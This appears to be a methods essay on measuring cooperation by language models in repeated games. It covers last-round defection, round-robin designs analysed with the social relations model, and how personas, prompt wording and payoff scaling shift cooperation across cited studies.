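In a known last round, no future cooperation is at stake, so a player that plans ahead will defect whatever it believes about its partner. If both players will defect in the last round, nothing they do in the round before can change that, so they should defect then too, and so on back to the first round. This argument, called backward induction, requires each player to expect the other to reason the same way.

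A planner can therefore defect in the last round without defecting earlier. Against tit-for-tat in a ten-round game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the best plan is to cooperate nine times and then defect, which earns 9 × 3 + 5 = 32 points. Cooperating throughout earns 30, and defecting in rounds nine and ten also earns 8 × 3 + 5 + 1 = 30.

Pal and colleagues changed the stated length of their games from "at least" ten rounds to exactly ten. GPT-5 then defected against every partner in the last round and never before it. Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in all ten rounds. No partner had defected before the last round, so GPT-5's defections could not have been retaliation.

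Affonso tested newer models, which were also told that the game had ten rounds. The table gives the percentage of games in which each model cooperated in the last two rounds.

| Model | Round nine | Round ten |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.9 | 58.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 64.8 | 56.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.9 | 32.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 47.1 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54.1 | 0.0 |
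| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.4 | 0.0 |

Gemini 3 Pro evidently used the information that the game was ending, since it went from cooperating in about half of its games to cooperating in none of 61. GPT-4.1 did almost the same. Claude Opus 4.6 showed no end effect, and Affonso suggests that it may value cooperation for its own sake. He compares its 57% cooperation rate with the 10% to 20% that human players typically reach in a last round. He also concedes that the Claude models may not be inclined to reason backward from the end.

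Claude Opus 4.6's 57% probably comes from cooperating in round ten with most partners who had just cooperated and with few others, rather than from indecision in each game. The models in the table played only scripted partners, some of which defected often, and Claude cooperated in just 4.5% of rounds after a partner's defection. Tit-for-tat, which ignores when the game ends, would behave in much the same way. In the prisoner's dilemma against Affonso's 13 scripted partners, tit-for-tat would cooperate in roughly 58% to 73% of last rounds, depending on how two of the partners open. The pool also contained other games, including one in which no single move is always best, so a planner's predicted rate of last-round cooperation is not zero in every game.

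A single-round game can test whether a model values cooperation for its own sake, because it offers the same incentives as a known last round. Claude Sonnet 4.5 nearly always defected in CoopEval's single-round games, yet it cooperated in 32.2% of the last rounds in Affonso's games. A model that valued cooperation for its own sake should cooperate in both. The comparison is weak because the prompts differed. In CoopEval, Tewolde and colleagues told the model to maximize its points, which can make a model defect even in a repeated game. A better test would give the same model both games with the same instructions. If it cooperated in the last round of the repeated game but not in the single-round game, it would probably be continuing an established pattern rather than treating the last round as a separate game.

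A narrower value could also produce that result. A model might care about repaying a partner who has cooperated nine times, and a single-round game gives it nobody to repay. To distinguish this from a failure to consider the end, an experimenter could ask the model in round ten whether its partner can respond to its move. If it answers correctly and still cooperates with partners who have cooperated, that strengthens the case for such a value. If it defects once the question has drawn its attention to the end, it had probably overlooked the end before.

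Reasoning ability does not explain which models defect at the end either. GPT-5 reasons before it answers, but so does Gemini 2.5 Pro, which cooperated to the end. GPT-4.1 is not a reasoning model, yet it defected in nearly every last round when it could write out its reasoning. Running the same model with and without room for an explanation would test whether writing helps it take the last round into account.

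Last-round defection can't show whether a model is learning, because defecting in the last round of a prisoner's dilemma is the best move against every partner. A fixed rule that counts rounds and defects in the tenth would produce the same record as GPT-5. The round in which a model first defects is more informative, because the best time to stop cooperating depends on the partner. Against tit-for-tat it is the last round, but against a partner that plays tit-for-tat for seven rounds and then always defects, it is round seven. An experimenter could have a model play several games against each of these partners and check whether its first defection moves to the best round against that partner.

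## Pairing every model with every other

A model's cooperation rate depends on both the model and its partners. To separate the two effects, an experimenter can pair every model with every other and record each model's cooperation rate against each partner in a table, with one row per model and one column per partner.

Psychologists use the same design, called a round robin, to study people. *Links between observational measures of children's emotion and reactive versus proactive aggression* gives the example of a researcher who records how often a child gets angry on a playground. The count depends partly on which other children are there, since some provoke more anger than others. In the paper's own study, each child therefore interacted with every other child in a small group.

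### Building the table

Sixteen models give a table of 256 cells, including 16 in which a model plays a copy of itself. A game between two different models fills two cells because it yields a cooperation rate for each player. The table therefore needs only 136 pairings. Tewolde and colleagues tested every match-up of their six models.

The models in each pairing should also swap seats, since the prompt usually calls one of them player A and may list that player's preferred option first. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) reports strong seat effects among four open models. In one game, the players scored only if they chose the same event, and player A preferred opera while player B preferred football. In 11 of 12 pairings, the models settled mostly or entirely on opera, whichever model was player A. Opera also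 came first in the prompt, so the order of the options could be the cause. In matching pennies, where one player wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ, player A finished up to 64 points ahead over 50 rounds when two of the larger models met. When the models reasoned step by step, player B had the advantage in 11 of 12 pairings. If one model had always been player A, its results would have included the seat's advantage or disadvantage.

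The experimenter should include self-play in the table but report it separately. In Affonso's study, most of the 16 models that played one another cooperated with copies of themselves about as much as with other models, or more. Including self-play will therefore tend to raise the average cooperation rate.

Scripted partners should fill several more columns. A script stays the same when developers release new models, so researchers can use it to compare models tested months apart. Scripts can also create situations that rarely arise when models play each other.

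The rounds of one game aren't independent, so the unit of analysis is the game, and each cell needs several games. Suppose a cell holds five games of ten rounds, and in each game the model either cooperates throughout or defects throughout, with equal probability. Treating the 50 rounds as independent gives a standard error of 7 percentage points for the cooperation rate, but the correct figure is 22, based on five independent games.

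### Splitting a cell into four parts

David Kenny and Larry La Voie developed a model for round-robin data in the late 1970s, according to Kenny, and named it the social relations model. For a cooperation table, it can be written as

rate(i, j) = m + a(i) + b(j) + g(i, j)

The mean of the whole table is m. The actor effect a(i) is how much more player i cooperates across its partners than the average player does. The partner effect b(j) is how much more players cooperate with j than with the average partner. The pair effect g(i, j) is whatever remains.

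In the example below, three players play against each other and against themselves. The reciprocator plays tit-for-tat for ten rounds, so it cooperates with the defector only in the first.

| Player | With reciprocator | With defector | With cooperator | Row mean | Actor effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocator | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.700 | +0.133 |
| Defector | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.567 |
| Cooperator | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.000 | +0.433 |
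| Column mean | 0.667 | 0.367 | 0.667 | 0.567 | |
| Partner effect | +0.100 | −0.200 | +0.100 | | |

Adding the two effects to the mean gives an expected cooperation rate of 0.567 + 0.133 − 0.200 = 0.5 for the reciprocator when it plays the defector. Its actual rate is 0.1, so the pair effect is −0.4. All the pair effects are listed below.

| Player | With reciprocator | With defector | With cooperator |
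|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocator | +0.2 | −0.4 | +0.2 |
| Defector | −0.1 | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| Cooperator | −0.1 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

No player learned anything in these games. The largest pair effect comes from tit-for-tat, a fixed rule, and even the defector and the cooperator, who ignore their partners, have pair effects that aren't zero. On average the three players cooperate less with the defector. The model applies that same drop to every player, so a player who doesn't change its behavior deviates from the model's prediction.

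Kenny explains in *Mathematics of the SRM* that separating the pair effect from chance requires more than one measurement of each pair, so each cell needs more than one game. If the games in a cell vary with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, it takes about 36 games to estimate the cell's average to within 10 points either way.

Actors also appear to differ more when each has fewer partners. In Kenny's example with six people, the variance of the estimated actor effects is 1.77. With the same data, it rises to 1.89 in groups of five and 2.11 in groups of four. A correction for group size gives 1.31 in all three cases. Anyone comparing how much models differ in two cross-play studies with different numbers of models therefore needs to apply this correction first. Kenny's formulas also allow for the empty cells on the diagonal, because people can't be paired with themselves. An experimenter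 who leaves out self-play has to make the same allowance.

Few studies of language models have used the model so far, and some that draw on it lack the design it requires. *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues, 2026) cites this literature in a study of debates between language-model agents, but it always puts the same language model on both sides, so it can't separate the effect of the speaker from that of its partner.

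### How a fixed rule produces pair effects

A short calculation shows where the pair effects in the example come from. Suppose player i cooperates at the rate c(i) + s(i) × q(j), where q(j) is its partner's cooperation rate and s(i) is how strongly player i responds to it. Both c and s are fixed. The pair effect is then

g(i, j) = (s(i) − average s) × (q(j) − average q)

The reciprocator's rate rises from 0.1 with a full defector to 1.0 with a full cooperator, so its s is 0.9. The other two players have an s of 0, so the average is 0.3. The partners' rates are 1, 0 and 1, which average 0.667. For the reciprocator paired with the defector, the formula gives (0.9 − 0.3) × (0 − 0.667) = −0.4, and it also gives the other eight values in the table. This kind of pair effect appears whenever players differ in how strongly they respond and partners differ in how much they cooperate.

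*Additive and multiplicative effects network models* (Hoff, 2018) adds a term of this form, the product of one number for the actor and one for the partner, to the social relations model. Fitting this term removes the pair effects that come from differences in a constant response. Any remaining pair effects are a better place to look for adaptation, though a fixed rule with a longer memory could also produce them.

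Programs written by language models show how large such effects can be. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) asked four models to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, then converted the strategies to Python. The programs played matches of 1,000 rounds. The language models made no decisions during the matches, so they could not learn about a partner, although a program may contain a rule for recognizing one.

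Gemini 2.5 Flash's cooperative programs cooperated in every round with one another but in only 8.8% of rounds with its aggressive programs. The aggressive programs cooperated in 8–9% of rounds, whichever programs they played. Applying the social relations model to these results gives a pair effect of −0.20 for cooperative programs with aggressive ones and +0.40 for aggressive programs with each other.

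The second number is partly an artifact. Adding the two strongly negative effects of the aggressive programs gives a predicted cooperation rate of −0.32, which is impossible, so the pair effect has to make up the difference. Kenny (1998), in *Social Relations Modeling Information*, recommends the model for measurements on an evenly spaced scale, not for yes-or-no data. Hoff's version can handle yes-or-no data and suits tables in which many rates are close to 0 or 1.

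### Testing one rule against all of a model's partners

Pair effects alone don't show adaptation, so the experimenter also sorts a model's moves by the outcome of the previous round and estimates the five memory-1 probabilities separately for each partner. If the model follows one memory-1 rule, these estimates should differ only by chance. To see how large the chance differences would be, the experimenter can fit a single rule to all the games, simulate it many times against the same scripts, and compare the simulated estimates with the real ones.

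The player who tries tit-for-tat for 50 rounds and then gives up on a random partner would fail this test. With the random partner, it cooperates after DC about a third of the time over 100 rounds. With a tit-for-tat partner who makes occasional mistakes, it has no reason to give up and cooperates every time after DC, so no single memory-1 rule fits its play with both partners.

The test needs the same outcomes to occur with different partners. In the three-player example, the reciprocator experiences only CC with the two cooperative partners, and only CD and DD with the defector. No outcome occurs with both kinds of partner, so one rule fits all the data no matter how the player chose its moves. It would help to add a column for a partner who tosses a fair coin and another for a tit-for-tat player who makes mistakes, because all four outcomes can occur with either.

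A model that fails the test may be adapting, or it may have a fixed rule that uses more than the last round. The rule may also depend on the round number, which would affect the results if some partners defect earlier than others. The experimenter can add the round before last and the round number to the rule and fit it again. If the expanded rule still doesn't fit, the next step is a test with matched histories.

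### When models face different opponents

A model's average also depends on how many partners of each kind are in the table. In the three-player example, the reciprocator cooperates 70% of the time. Adding two more copies of the defector lowers the reciprocator's average to 46%, although it plays as before. Studies of language models often include near-copies, such as the same model with and without reasoning.

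*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) shows how this problem affects rankings. In its example, three agents have the same average score until a copy of one is added, which makes another look better. The paper proposes Nash averaging, which gives all copies of an agent the combined weight of one. Nash averaging covers two-player zero-sum games, and *Deviation Ratings* (2025) proposes a more general method that is also unaffected by copies. Both methods rate players by their results, so they don't measure how cooperative a model is.

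A more serious problem arises when models meet different kinds of opponents. In Affonso's study, the nine frontier models met only scripts, while the sixteen mostly cheaper models also met one another. According to the supplement, each model's overall cooperation rate covers all ten cooperation games and every opponent that model faced. The paper then ranks all 25 models together. It compares Claude Opus 4.6 (71.5%), which met only scripts, with GPT-5 Nano (1.5%), which mostly met other models.

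The published response rates allow a rough correction. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 4.5% of rounds after its partner defected and in 92.8% after its partner cooperated. Leaving out round one, its cooperation rate is therefore

4.5% + 88.3% × (its partner's cooperation rate)

This comes to 22% if its partners cooperate 20% of the time, and 84% if they cooperate 90% of the time. Its actual partners cooperated in about 72% of the rounds before its moves, which gives 68%. Including its 100% cooperation in round one brings the average to about 71.5%, the reported figure. The table shows the same calculation for other models, in percent.

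| Model | Opponents | Partners' actual cooperation | Reported rate | With 20% cooperative partners | With 50% | With 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Scripts | 72 | 71.5 | 22 | 49 | 84 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Models and scripts | 50 | 39.8 | 18 | 37 | 62 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Models and scripts | 62 | 56.8 | 17 | 42 | 75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Models and scripts | 39 | 28.5 | 20 | 33 | 50 |
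| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Models and scripts | 27 | 8.3 | 7 | 9 | 12 |
| GPT-4o Mini | Models and scripts | 56 | 50.3 | 28 | 43 | 62 |
| GPT-5.4 | Scripts | 66 | 48.4 | 17 | 35 | 59 |
| GPT-5 Mini | Models and scripts | 32 | 6.3 | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| GPT-5 Nano | Models and scripts | 31 | 1.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The models' ranking by cooperation rate depends on how often their partners cooperate. Claude Opus 4.6 is the most cooperative model in the table when its partners cooperate half of the time. GPT-4o Mini overtakes it when partners cooperate less than about 35% of the time, because GPT-4o Mini more often cooperates after a partner defects.

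The estimates assume that a model's two response rates would stay the same with other partners, which the one-rule test would have to establish. They also combine ten different games. The partners' cooperation also depends partly on the model itself, because many opponents respond to what it does. For example, GPT-5 Nano's partners defected often partly because it defected first.

Affonso's main finding, that models differ greatly in cooperation, still holds after the correction. GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperates with anyone, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 often cooperates with cooperative partners. But the correction lowers the headline ratio of 48 to 1. By these estimates, the two models would differ by a factor of about 18 if both had partners that cooperated 20% of the time, and by at most about 44 if their partners cooperated at any other shared rate.

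The gap in cooperation between Anthropic's cheaper and more expensive models also shrinks when their partners are equally cooperative. Affonso reports a difference of 30 points and suggests that cooperation rises with model capacity. In rounds two to ten, Claude Opus 4.6's cooperation rate was about 32 points higher than Claude Haiku 4.5's. The gap would be about 12 points if both models had partners as cooperative as Haiku's, and about 17 if both had partners as cooperative as Opus's.

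The decline in cooperation across OpenAI's small models is better supported, because they all faced the same opponents. Cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini. From GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini, that is an eightfold fall, while defection rose from about 50% to 94% of rounds, less than double. Affonso is therefore mistaken in warning that a company making this upgrade would get a model that defects 33 times as often; 33 is the ratio of GPT-4o Mini's cooperation rate to GPT-5 Nano's. The later recovery with GPT-5.4 is based on comparing results from the two designs, but its direction is reliable, since GPT-5 Mini would cooperate in only about a tenth of rounds even with fully cooperative partners.

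The rise in cooperation among Google's models, from Gemini 2.0 Flash to Gemini 3 Flash, also took place within one pool of opponents. The last step, from Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3 Flash, is less certain than it looks from the raw figures. Gemini 3 Flash cooperated twice as often, but its partners also cooperated more, probably in response to it. Gemini 2.5 Flash would cooperate more than Gemini 3 Flash with partners who cooperate less than about 27% of the time. The study can't confirm that the trend extends beyond the Flash models, because Gemini 3 Pro met only scripts and no older Pro model was included, although Affonso cites Gemini 3 Pro's 56.2% as confirmation.

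Affonso also concludes that the developer is the strongest predictor of cooperation, but Anthropic's models were the most cooperative only among the frontier models. Those models all played against scripted opponents, and the four from Anthropic cooperated in 69% to 71.5% of rounds, compared with 23% to 56% for the five from OpenAI and Google. Among the cheaper models, Anthropic's two Haiku versions cooperated in about 40% of rounds, which is between the rates of the most and least cooperative models from both OpenAI and Google.

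All 25 models played scripted partners and the full data are public, so a researcher could compare the models fairly without running new games. This would mean recalculating every model's rate against the scripts alone, giving each script and each game the same weight.

### Large models paired with a small one

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos had each of four models play the prisoner's dilemma against every other. They used two sizes of Llama 3 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and two of Qwen2.5 (32 and 72 billion). Each of the 12 ordered pairings played ten 50-round games. The models had to answer with one word, "Cooperate" or "Defect", and the prompt told them to maximize their own payoff.

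The three larger models cooperated in every round of self-play, while Llama-3-8B cooperated in about 2%. In cross-play, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos report how far play was from mutual defection. In the prisoner's dilemma, their measure is equal to

√(2x² + 2y²)

where x and y are the two players' cooperation rates. The distance is 0 if both players always defect and 2 if both always cooperate. It was exactly 2 in every game between two larger models. In the pairings with Llama-3-8B it averaged 0.07 to 0.09, which means that the larger model cooperated in at most about three of 50 rounds on average.

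Any player that soon stops cooperating with a defector would produce this result. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos say the larger models play the best response, but tit-for-tat and grim trigger would also defect from round two onward. The larger models' games with one another contain only mutual cooperation, and their games with the 8B model contain almost none, so there is nothing to compare in a one-rule test.

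The pair effects in this table also understate how strongly the larger models respond to their partners. Suppose these models cooperate at a rate of 1 with each other and 0.05 with Llama-3-8B, which always defects. The pair effect between a larger model and Llama-3-8B is then −0.18, compared with −0.4 for the reciprocator and the defector, although the larger models respond as strongly as the reciprocator. Three of the four players now withdraw cooperation from Llama-3-8B, so most of the drop counts as that model's partner effect, which is −0.53. If every player responded in the same way, the pair effects could be close to zero even though all of them reacted strongly to their partners.

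Each game had only two players, and the larger models still cooperated fully when they played each other. The experiment therefore supports a narrower claim than that of Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, who call the small model's defection contagious and write that a single such agent "collapses cooperation" in mixed populations. Defection could spread further only if players saw how their partners had treated others, or played in larger groups.

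Ten cooperative games don't prove that a pairing always cooperates. A pairing that broke down in a quarter of all games would still have a 6% chance of showing no breakdown in ten. With only one small model in the study, the difference could also be due to something other than size.

The result also depends on what the moves are called. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos renamed them "Circle" and "Square" in self-play, the larger models' cooperation fell to between 36% and 52%, while Llama-3-8B's rose to 72%. They trace this to an internal response to the word "Cooperate", but they ran cross-play only with the original names. Letting the models reason step by step weakened both the cooperation between larger models and the collapse with the small one.

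A weaker partner has a milder effect when the players share a goal. In the card game Hanabi, players work for a joint score and see everyone's cards except their own. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) added one copy of Grok 3 Mini, which averaged 14.9 points in self-play, to teams of o4-mini, which averaged 11.3. The mixed teams generally scored between those two averages. A table of such scores could have small pair effects, since no player has a reason to retaliate.

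### Mixed groups of six

Cross-play in larger groups also requires varying how many seats each model has. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.20, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Qwen3-235B and Claude Haiku 4.5, which are newer than most models in the other studies. Six players each started with 40 units and contributed 0, 2 or 4 of them in each of ten rounds. If the total fell short of 120, an equal share of 2 units per player per round, everyone lost their remaining units with a stated probability.

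In one set of games, one model played with five identical scripts that always contributed 0, 2 or 4 units. For every model except Grok, the type of partner explained 69% to 92% of the variation in contributions, while the probability of loss and its interaction with the partner explained at most 5%. For a player who always gave the best response, the probability of loss would have explained half of it.

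A fixed rule can account for much of this partner effect. Suppose a player contributes 2 units a round until the group has reached the target or no longer can. That player contributes 20 units in total with partners who give an equal share, and 12 with partners who give nothing or the maximum. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite contributed about 14 units with partners who gave nothing and 11 with partners who gave the maximum. It contributed almost nothing once the outcome was settled, so its contributions depended on the history of the game, but they didn't require an estimate of what kind of partners it had.

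Huynh and colleagues also ran 1,500 games in which two different models shared the six seats, testing every pair of models in every possible split. Groups made up only of Gemini always reached the target, but only 11 of 30 groups did when Qwen took one seat.

Qwen usually contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last, for a total of 18. If the other five players each contributed exactly an equal share, the group finished with 118 units, 2 short of the target. When the group needed one more round of equal shares, Qwen gave nothing in 92% of cases and Gemini in 0.1%. Qwen also skipped the last round in self-play, whether or not the group needed its contribution, so this wasn't a response to Gemini. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to contribute more than its share, so its groups could still reach the target without those 2 units.

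Huynh and colleagues calculate that if Qwen had contributed 2 units wherever it contributed zero in the last round, 92% of the 323 failed groups that included it would have succeeded. The calculation holds every other move fixed, which is reasonable because nobody can respond to a last-round move. The models' seats are a possible confounder, because each model occupied a block of neighboring seats that stayed the same across all the games with a given combination of models and probability of loss. An experimenter could draw the seats at random for each game and replace Qwen with a script that contributes 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last. If Gemini's groups fail about as often with the script as with Qwen, Qwen's fixed habit is enough to explain the failures.

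## Varying personas and prompts

Cross-play changes a model's partners but usually keeps the same prompt, so the habits it reveals may come from the prompt as much as from the model. Prompts differ in how they word the rules, and many also give the model a persona, meaning a character or attitude such as "You are selfish". A disposition should persist across prompts for the same game, but many apparent dispositions change with the prompt.

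### Whose disposition an experiment measures

An experimenter may want to study a model itself or an agent that someone has built from it. A neutral prompt, which gives the rules and payoffs but no goal or character, is the natural choice for studying the model itself. It allows different models to be compared under the same conditions, and behavior under it is a better guide to what a model will do in situations its instructions don't cover. For example, a scheduling agent's instructions are unlikely to specify how often it should forgive another agent for breaking an agreement.

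People and other agents always meet a model with its instructions in place, and those instructions can decide how an encounter goes. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, GPT-4 agents played the prisoner's dilemma with people. Their prompts differed only in a role description that made the agents cooperative, selfish or fair. Only the fair agents overcame the "machine penalty", people's tendency to cooperate less with machines than with one another. No one could have predicted this difference by testing GPT-4 under a neutral prompt.

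A neutral prompt is still one wording among many, and chat models keep the default character their developers trained into them even when the prompt gives no persona. Results for a deployed agent may stop applying as soon as its operator edits the prompt. An experiment can study both the model and the effect of its instructions by including a condition with no persona. The results of that condition, averaged over many wordings, describe the model, and the change under each persona shows how much instructions can change its behavior.

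### Crossing persona, wording and partner

In a crossed design, the experimenter combines every persona with every wording and every scripted partner. Three persona conditions (none, cooperative and selfish), ten wordings of each, four partners and ten games per combination make 1,200 games. Changing one factor at a time would take fewer games, but it could miss a persona that affects play only against partners who defect.

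The wordings have to keep the persona's meaning, which is hard to do. *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?* (2026) gave agents low agreeableness, a personality trait, and found that they did much worse at bargaining and at open-ended research. Paraphrasing the trait in neutral language showed that negatively loaded adjectives had amplified the effect, and the remaining effect depended on the model. "Ruthless" and "puts its own interests first" are therefore not interchangeable descriptions of a selfish agent.

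A logistic regression can separate two things a persona might do. It might change how often the model cooperates in general, or how strongly the model responds to its partner. Let S be 1 under the selfish persona and 0 without a persona, and let L be 1 if the partner cooperated in the last round and 0 if it defected. Then

ln [p / (1 − p)] = a + b·S + c·L + d·S·L

where p is the probability of cooperating and p / (1 − p) is the odds. The table shows some examples with a = −2 and c = 4.

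| Effect of the persona | b | d | Cooperates after a defection | Cooperates after cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 12% | 88% |
| Lowers the level | −1 | 0 | 5% | 73% |
| Weakens the response | 0 | −2 | 12% | 50% |
| Does both | −1 | −2 | 5% | 27% |

The coefficient a sets how often the model cooperates without a persona after the partner defects, here 12% of the time. With c = 4, the partner's cooperation multiplies the odds of cooperating by about 55. On its own, b = −1 means that the persona cuts the odds to 37% of what they were, whatever the partner did. Adding d = −2 means that the partner's cooperation multiplies the odds by only 7.4 under the persona.

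A change in level also changes the gap in percentage points. In the second row, the gap between the two situations falls from 76 points to 68, although the response coefficient is still 4. With b = −6, the two rates would be about 0% and 2%, and the experimenter would need a great many games to tell whether the model still responded to its partner. If a rate is exactly 0% or 100%, the estimated coefficients grow without limit. A penalized regression can keep them finite, but the experimenter should report the raw rates as well.

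A fuller regression adds the model's own last move, the round number and a separate intercept for each wording. None of these terms measures learning, so to test whether a persona affects it, the experimenter can add the partner's cooperation rate before the last round and its product with S.

### How many wordings and how many games

Suppose that a model's average cooperation varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and that games with the same wording vary with a standard deviation of 30. With W wordings and R games for each, the standard error of the overall average is

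√(20²/W + 30²/(W·R))

With 100 games in total, the standard error is 14.5 points for two wordings with 50 games each, 7 points for ten wordings with ten games each, and 5.4 points for 20 wordings with five games each. Playing more games with the same two wordings would never bring the standard error below 14 points.

With ten separate wordings for each of two personas, the difference between the personas has a standard error of about 10 points, so only differences of about 20 points or more would be distinguishable from noise. Ten wordings per persona is therefore a reasonable minimum for detecting large effects. It also lets the experimenter estimate how much results vary between wordings, which is nearly impossible with two. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, likewise rate two prompt variants as weaker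 evidence than a sweep across several.

### Adding one sentence about the goal

Pal and colleagues found five different strategies under their neutral prompt. They then repeated the questions with one of nine sentences added to the prompt. The table gives the strategy closest to each model's answers.

| Added sentence | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
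| "Exploit the other agent as much as possible" | Always defect | Always defect | Always defect | Always defect | Always defect |
| "Try to get more points than the other agent" | Always defect | Always defect | Always defect | Always defect | Grim trigger |
| "Maximize your own number of points" | Always defect | Always defect | Always defect | Win-stay lose-shift | Grim trigger |
| "Think about winning" | Always defect | Always defect | Always defect | Win-stay lose-shift | Grim trigger |
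| "Play like a pro" | Win-stay lose-shift | Little change | Little change | Little change | Grim trigger |
| "Accumulate many points, but do not exploit" | Always cooperate | Forgiver | Always cooperate | Forgiver | Forgiver |
| "Maximize your points, keep in mind the other's welfare" | Forgiver | Near always cooperate | Forgiver | Forgiver | Forgiver |
| "Think about fair outcomes" | Forgiver | Near always cooperate | Forgiver | Forgiver | Forgiver |
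| "Be a saint" | Always cooperate | Always cooperate | Always cooperate | Always cooperate | Forgiver |

Pal and colleagues conclude that prompts can easily steer the models. All five models defected when instructed to exploit the other agent, although GPT-5 and Llama sometimes cooperated in round one. But any model that follows instructions would defect under that prompt, so we can infer little from this result about how the models would play without it.

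Telling a model to get more points than the other agent changes the aim of the game. Over ten rounds against tit-for-tat, a model that always defects wins by 14 points to 9, while cooperating throughout gives both players 30. Defecting is therefore a sensible response to this instruction, even though it earns less than half as many points as cooperating.

"Maximize your own number of points" is more revealing because it adds almost nothing to the neutral prompt, which already defined the models' final reward as the total points they accumulated. The three models that switched to defection would lose points against any partner who retaliates. They seem to have responded to the sentence's competitive tone, since the incentives had not changed.

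Llama gave grim-trigger answers after four quite different sentences, as it had when the prompt mentioned a stopping probability. Perhaps almost any added text that doesn't mention fairness or the other player has this effect. A control sentence unrelated to the game, such as a remark about the date, would show how much of each change comes from the goal and how much from adding text. Each goal also had only one wording.

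### Personality traits and life stories

Early persona experiments used models that are now obsolete. In *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, Phelps and Russell (2023) gave GPT-3.5 cooperative, competitive, altruistic and selfish personas. The model played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against different kinds of partners, and a single-round dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide a sum of money. Its behavior matched the personas to some extent, mainly in the dictator game. In the repeated game, the cooperative personas showed some signs of returning a partner's cooperation.

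Later experiments used the Big Five, a standard psychological description of personality by openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, tested GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5. Each model first filled in a personality questionnaire, then played repeated prisoner's dilemmas with or without its own scores in the prompt. Finally, the researchers set one trait at a time to its minimum or maximum and left the other four at their measured values.

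In *How steering an AI's personality changes the way it interacts with others*, Hedrih (2026) summarizes the results as showing that agreeableness was the main trait that promoted cooperation in all three models, and that the other traits had little effect. This finding is less informative than it sounds because agreeableness is partly defined as a tendency to trust and cooperate, so setting it to the maximum comes close to telling the model to cooperate.

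The models also cooperated more when the prompt gave them their own questionnaire scores. If the questionnaire had measured a disposition that already governed their play, repeating the scores should have made little difference. The models had rated themselves as more agreeable than the average person, so the scores probably worked as an instruction to be agreeable. This is a reason to watch how a model plays rather than rely on its questionnaire answers.

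Of the three models, the older ones became easier to exploit when they cooperated more, whereas the newer ones remained cautious with uncooperative opponents and cooperated with those who reciprocated. In the regression, the persona mainly raised the older models' level of cooperation, while the newer models kept more of their response to the partner. A cooperation rate averaged over all opponents would obscure this difference. *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering* avoids this by reporting separate rates for forgiveness, retaliation and openness to exploitation. That 2025 study changed Mistral-Nemo's Big Five traits by altering its activations instead of its prompt.

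A persona can also be a short life story. In *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 such stories, including those of a trusting psychology student and a mechanic who had been cheated in business. Four small open models (Ministral 3 3B, Phi-4 14B, Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 4 E4B) played these characters in European Portuguese, always against GPT-4.1 mini. In each of 15 rounds, the two players exchanged messages and then chose to split or steal, with the usual payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1.

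Both players chose to split in about 74% of rounds, and one exploited the other in fewer than 11%. Phi-4 and Ministral split in every round of most sessions, whichever persona they played. The two Gemma models varied more. The model therefore seems to have mattered at least as much as the persona, but the evidence about individual personas is thin because Leon and colleagues ran only one session for each of the 160 combinations of twenty personas, four models and two temperature settings.

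Leon and colleagues also report that "analytical" personas exploited the partner most. That group has only two personas, and one is a student who loves risk and prefers high rewards to safety, so the result may reflect that one description. They acknowledge that the partner had no fixed strategy, so a persona could affect the outcome by influencing the partner's moves through the conversation. Ministral also often announced its decision at the end of its message, before the partner had chosen. Scripting the partner's moves would have removed both problems.

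### Payoff scale and prompt language

Multiplying every payoff in a game by the same positive number doesn't change the players' incentives. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, used this to test whether models respond to features of the prompt that shouldn't matter. They ran ten games for each combination of five models, ten payoff scales from 0.01 to 1,000, five languages and four pairings of cooperative and selfish personas, for a total of 10,000 games. In each game, a model played ten rounds against a copy of itself, with the number of rounds announced.

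The design extends *FAIRGAME* (2025), in which Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues wrote software for testing combinations of personas, languages and payoffs and ran it on four older models in February 2025. Both studies present the game as a criminal interrogation and state the payoffs as penalties. At scale 1, each player's penalty is 2 if both cooperate and 6 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector's penalty is 0 and the partner's is 10.

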